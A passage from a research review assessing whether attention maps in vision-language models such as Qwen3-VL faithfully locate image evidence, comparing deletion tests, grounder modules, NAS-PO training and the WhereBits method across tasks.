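Some attention maps pass deletion tests. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, added a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Before each reasoning step, the model writes what it needs to check in the image. The grounder uses this text to attend to the image and condenses the result into 32 vectors, which the model takes as input before continuing.

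The grounder's training directly rewards attention maps that resemble a map from SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The model receives this additional reward only when its final answer is right, and the reward is larger when the KL divergence between the two maps is smaller.

The researchers then masked the regions that the grounder attended to most and measured accuracy on V*:

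| Masked regions | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | – |
| Random | 77.7 | −6.1 |
| Most attended | 36.5 | −47.3 |

An accuracy of 36.5% is close to random guessing on V*, so hiding these regions removed nearly all the useful evidence. This is the strongest deletion result here for any attention map, and it has a proper control. But it applies to a module designed to fetch evidence for the answer, not to the attention in the model's ordinary layers. V* also suits the test because its targets are tiny, and once a mask covers one, the rest of the image rarely reveals the answer.

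The grounder's attention may be faithful because of the design rather than the reward for matching SigLIP's map. The 32 vectors can carry only what the grounder has read from the image. Removing the reward lowered accuracy on V* by only 1.2 points, and Zhu and colleagues report the masking test only for the full method.

*NAS-PO* (An, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a VLM's ordinary attention. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and learns from the answers that score better than the others. NAS-PO splits the last layer's attention into the total amount on the image and its distribution within the image. It gives more weight to answers during which the model attended strongly to the image, and when an answer is right, it reinforces both the amount and the distribution.

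The researchers measured how sensitive the trained model was to the patches it attended to. They ranked the patches by attention after subtracting an estimate of the attention pattern due to sinks, then replaced the top 15% with the image's average colour and measured the share of correct answers that became wrong. They did the same with the bottom 15% and defined sensitivity as the difference between the two rates. For Qwen3-VL-8B, sensitivity averaged 0.13 after ordinary GRPO training and 0.31 with NAS-PO.

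Even the lower figure is modest evidence in favour of attention, since GRPO doesn't train attention directly. But the control uses the least attended patches, which are often blank, so it is easier to beat than a control using random patches.

Sensitivity may have risen from 0.13 to 0.31 because NAS-PO made attention a better guide to the evidence, or because it made the model rely more on the image. Suppose the attention maps locate the evidence in a third of cases both before and after training, while the share of correct answers that require the image rises from 40% to 90%. Sensitivity would then rise from 0.13 to 0.30 without any improvement in the maps. VPPO, which encourages models to use the image without training attention directly, reached 0.22, so greater reliance on the image probably accounts for part of the rise. Ranking the patches by the GRPO model's attention and hiding them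 from the NAS-PO model would distinguish between the two explanations.

One study also supports ordinary attention averages. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) studied how VLMs read charts. For each token of the answer, they combine the attention to the image over all heads and layers and draw it over the chart. They conclude from a deletion test that the maps are causally faithful. Charts may be easier than X-rays, because much of a chart is empty and the number that answers a question often appears in only one place. A map that only highlighted ink over blank paper would beat random deletion, so the most informative control would hide equally detailed parts of the same chart.

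### Why the results disagree

How researchers build the attention map makes a large difference. Fu and colleagues averaged Qwen3-VL-8B's attention over heads and layers on questions about COCO photographs. The map peaked at the top left image token for 89% of the questions. The peak fell on the object being asked about only 9.7% of the time, while a random token would have fallen on it 19.3% of the time.

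Their own method, WhereBits, compares each head's attention under the question with its attention under a general request to describe the image. It gives more weight to layers where the question strongly redistributes attention. On average across models, WhereBits hit the object 72% of the time, compared with 22% for average attention. In a combined deletion and insertion test on COCO, it also ranked first among the maps they compared. The attention weights therefore contained the object's location, but averaging them obscured it.

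WhereBits scores a token by the log of the ratio of its two attention shares, much like the ratio in PriorTR. On a Bayesian reading, this score is a log-likelihood, so the map that did best in this test isn't the posterior.

The results also depend on the task. In the AnswerMap experiments, the same layer of the same model beat random deletion on TextVQA but not on GQA. The GRPO model in the NAS-PO study had a sensitivity of 0.27 on MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, but only 0.01 on MMK12, a set of school-level questions. A model that can answer mostly from the text will show little sensitivity, however good its attention map is.

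Even within one model family, attention from the selected layer agreed with the model's own pointing much better in Qwen3-VL-8B than in Qwen3-VL-4B.

Training can make attention peak in the right anatomy more often without making it a better guide to what the answers depend on. Tuning all of MedGemma's layers raised the share of cases in which attention peaked inside the radiologists' outlines from 7.2% to 42.9%, but on PadChest the correlation between attention and causal importance changed from −0.098 to −0.168. Zhu and colleagues' grounder had a more direct link to the answer, because their model reads the vectors it extracts.

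Studies that hide one small patch at a time will miss evidence that several patches share. *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found, as *AnswerMap* summarises it, that the faithfulness of attention varies between inputs. For many inputs, no attended region was necessary on its own. The model may not have used those regions, or each may have contained enough evidence to replace the others, like the car and its reflection. Hiding all the attended regions together would distinguish these cases, because the answer should change only in the second.
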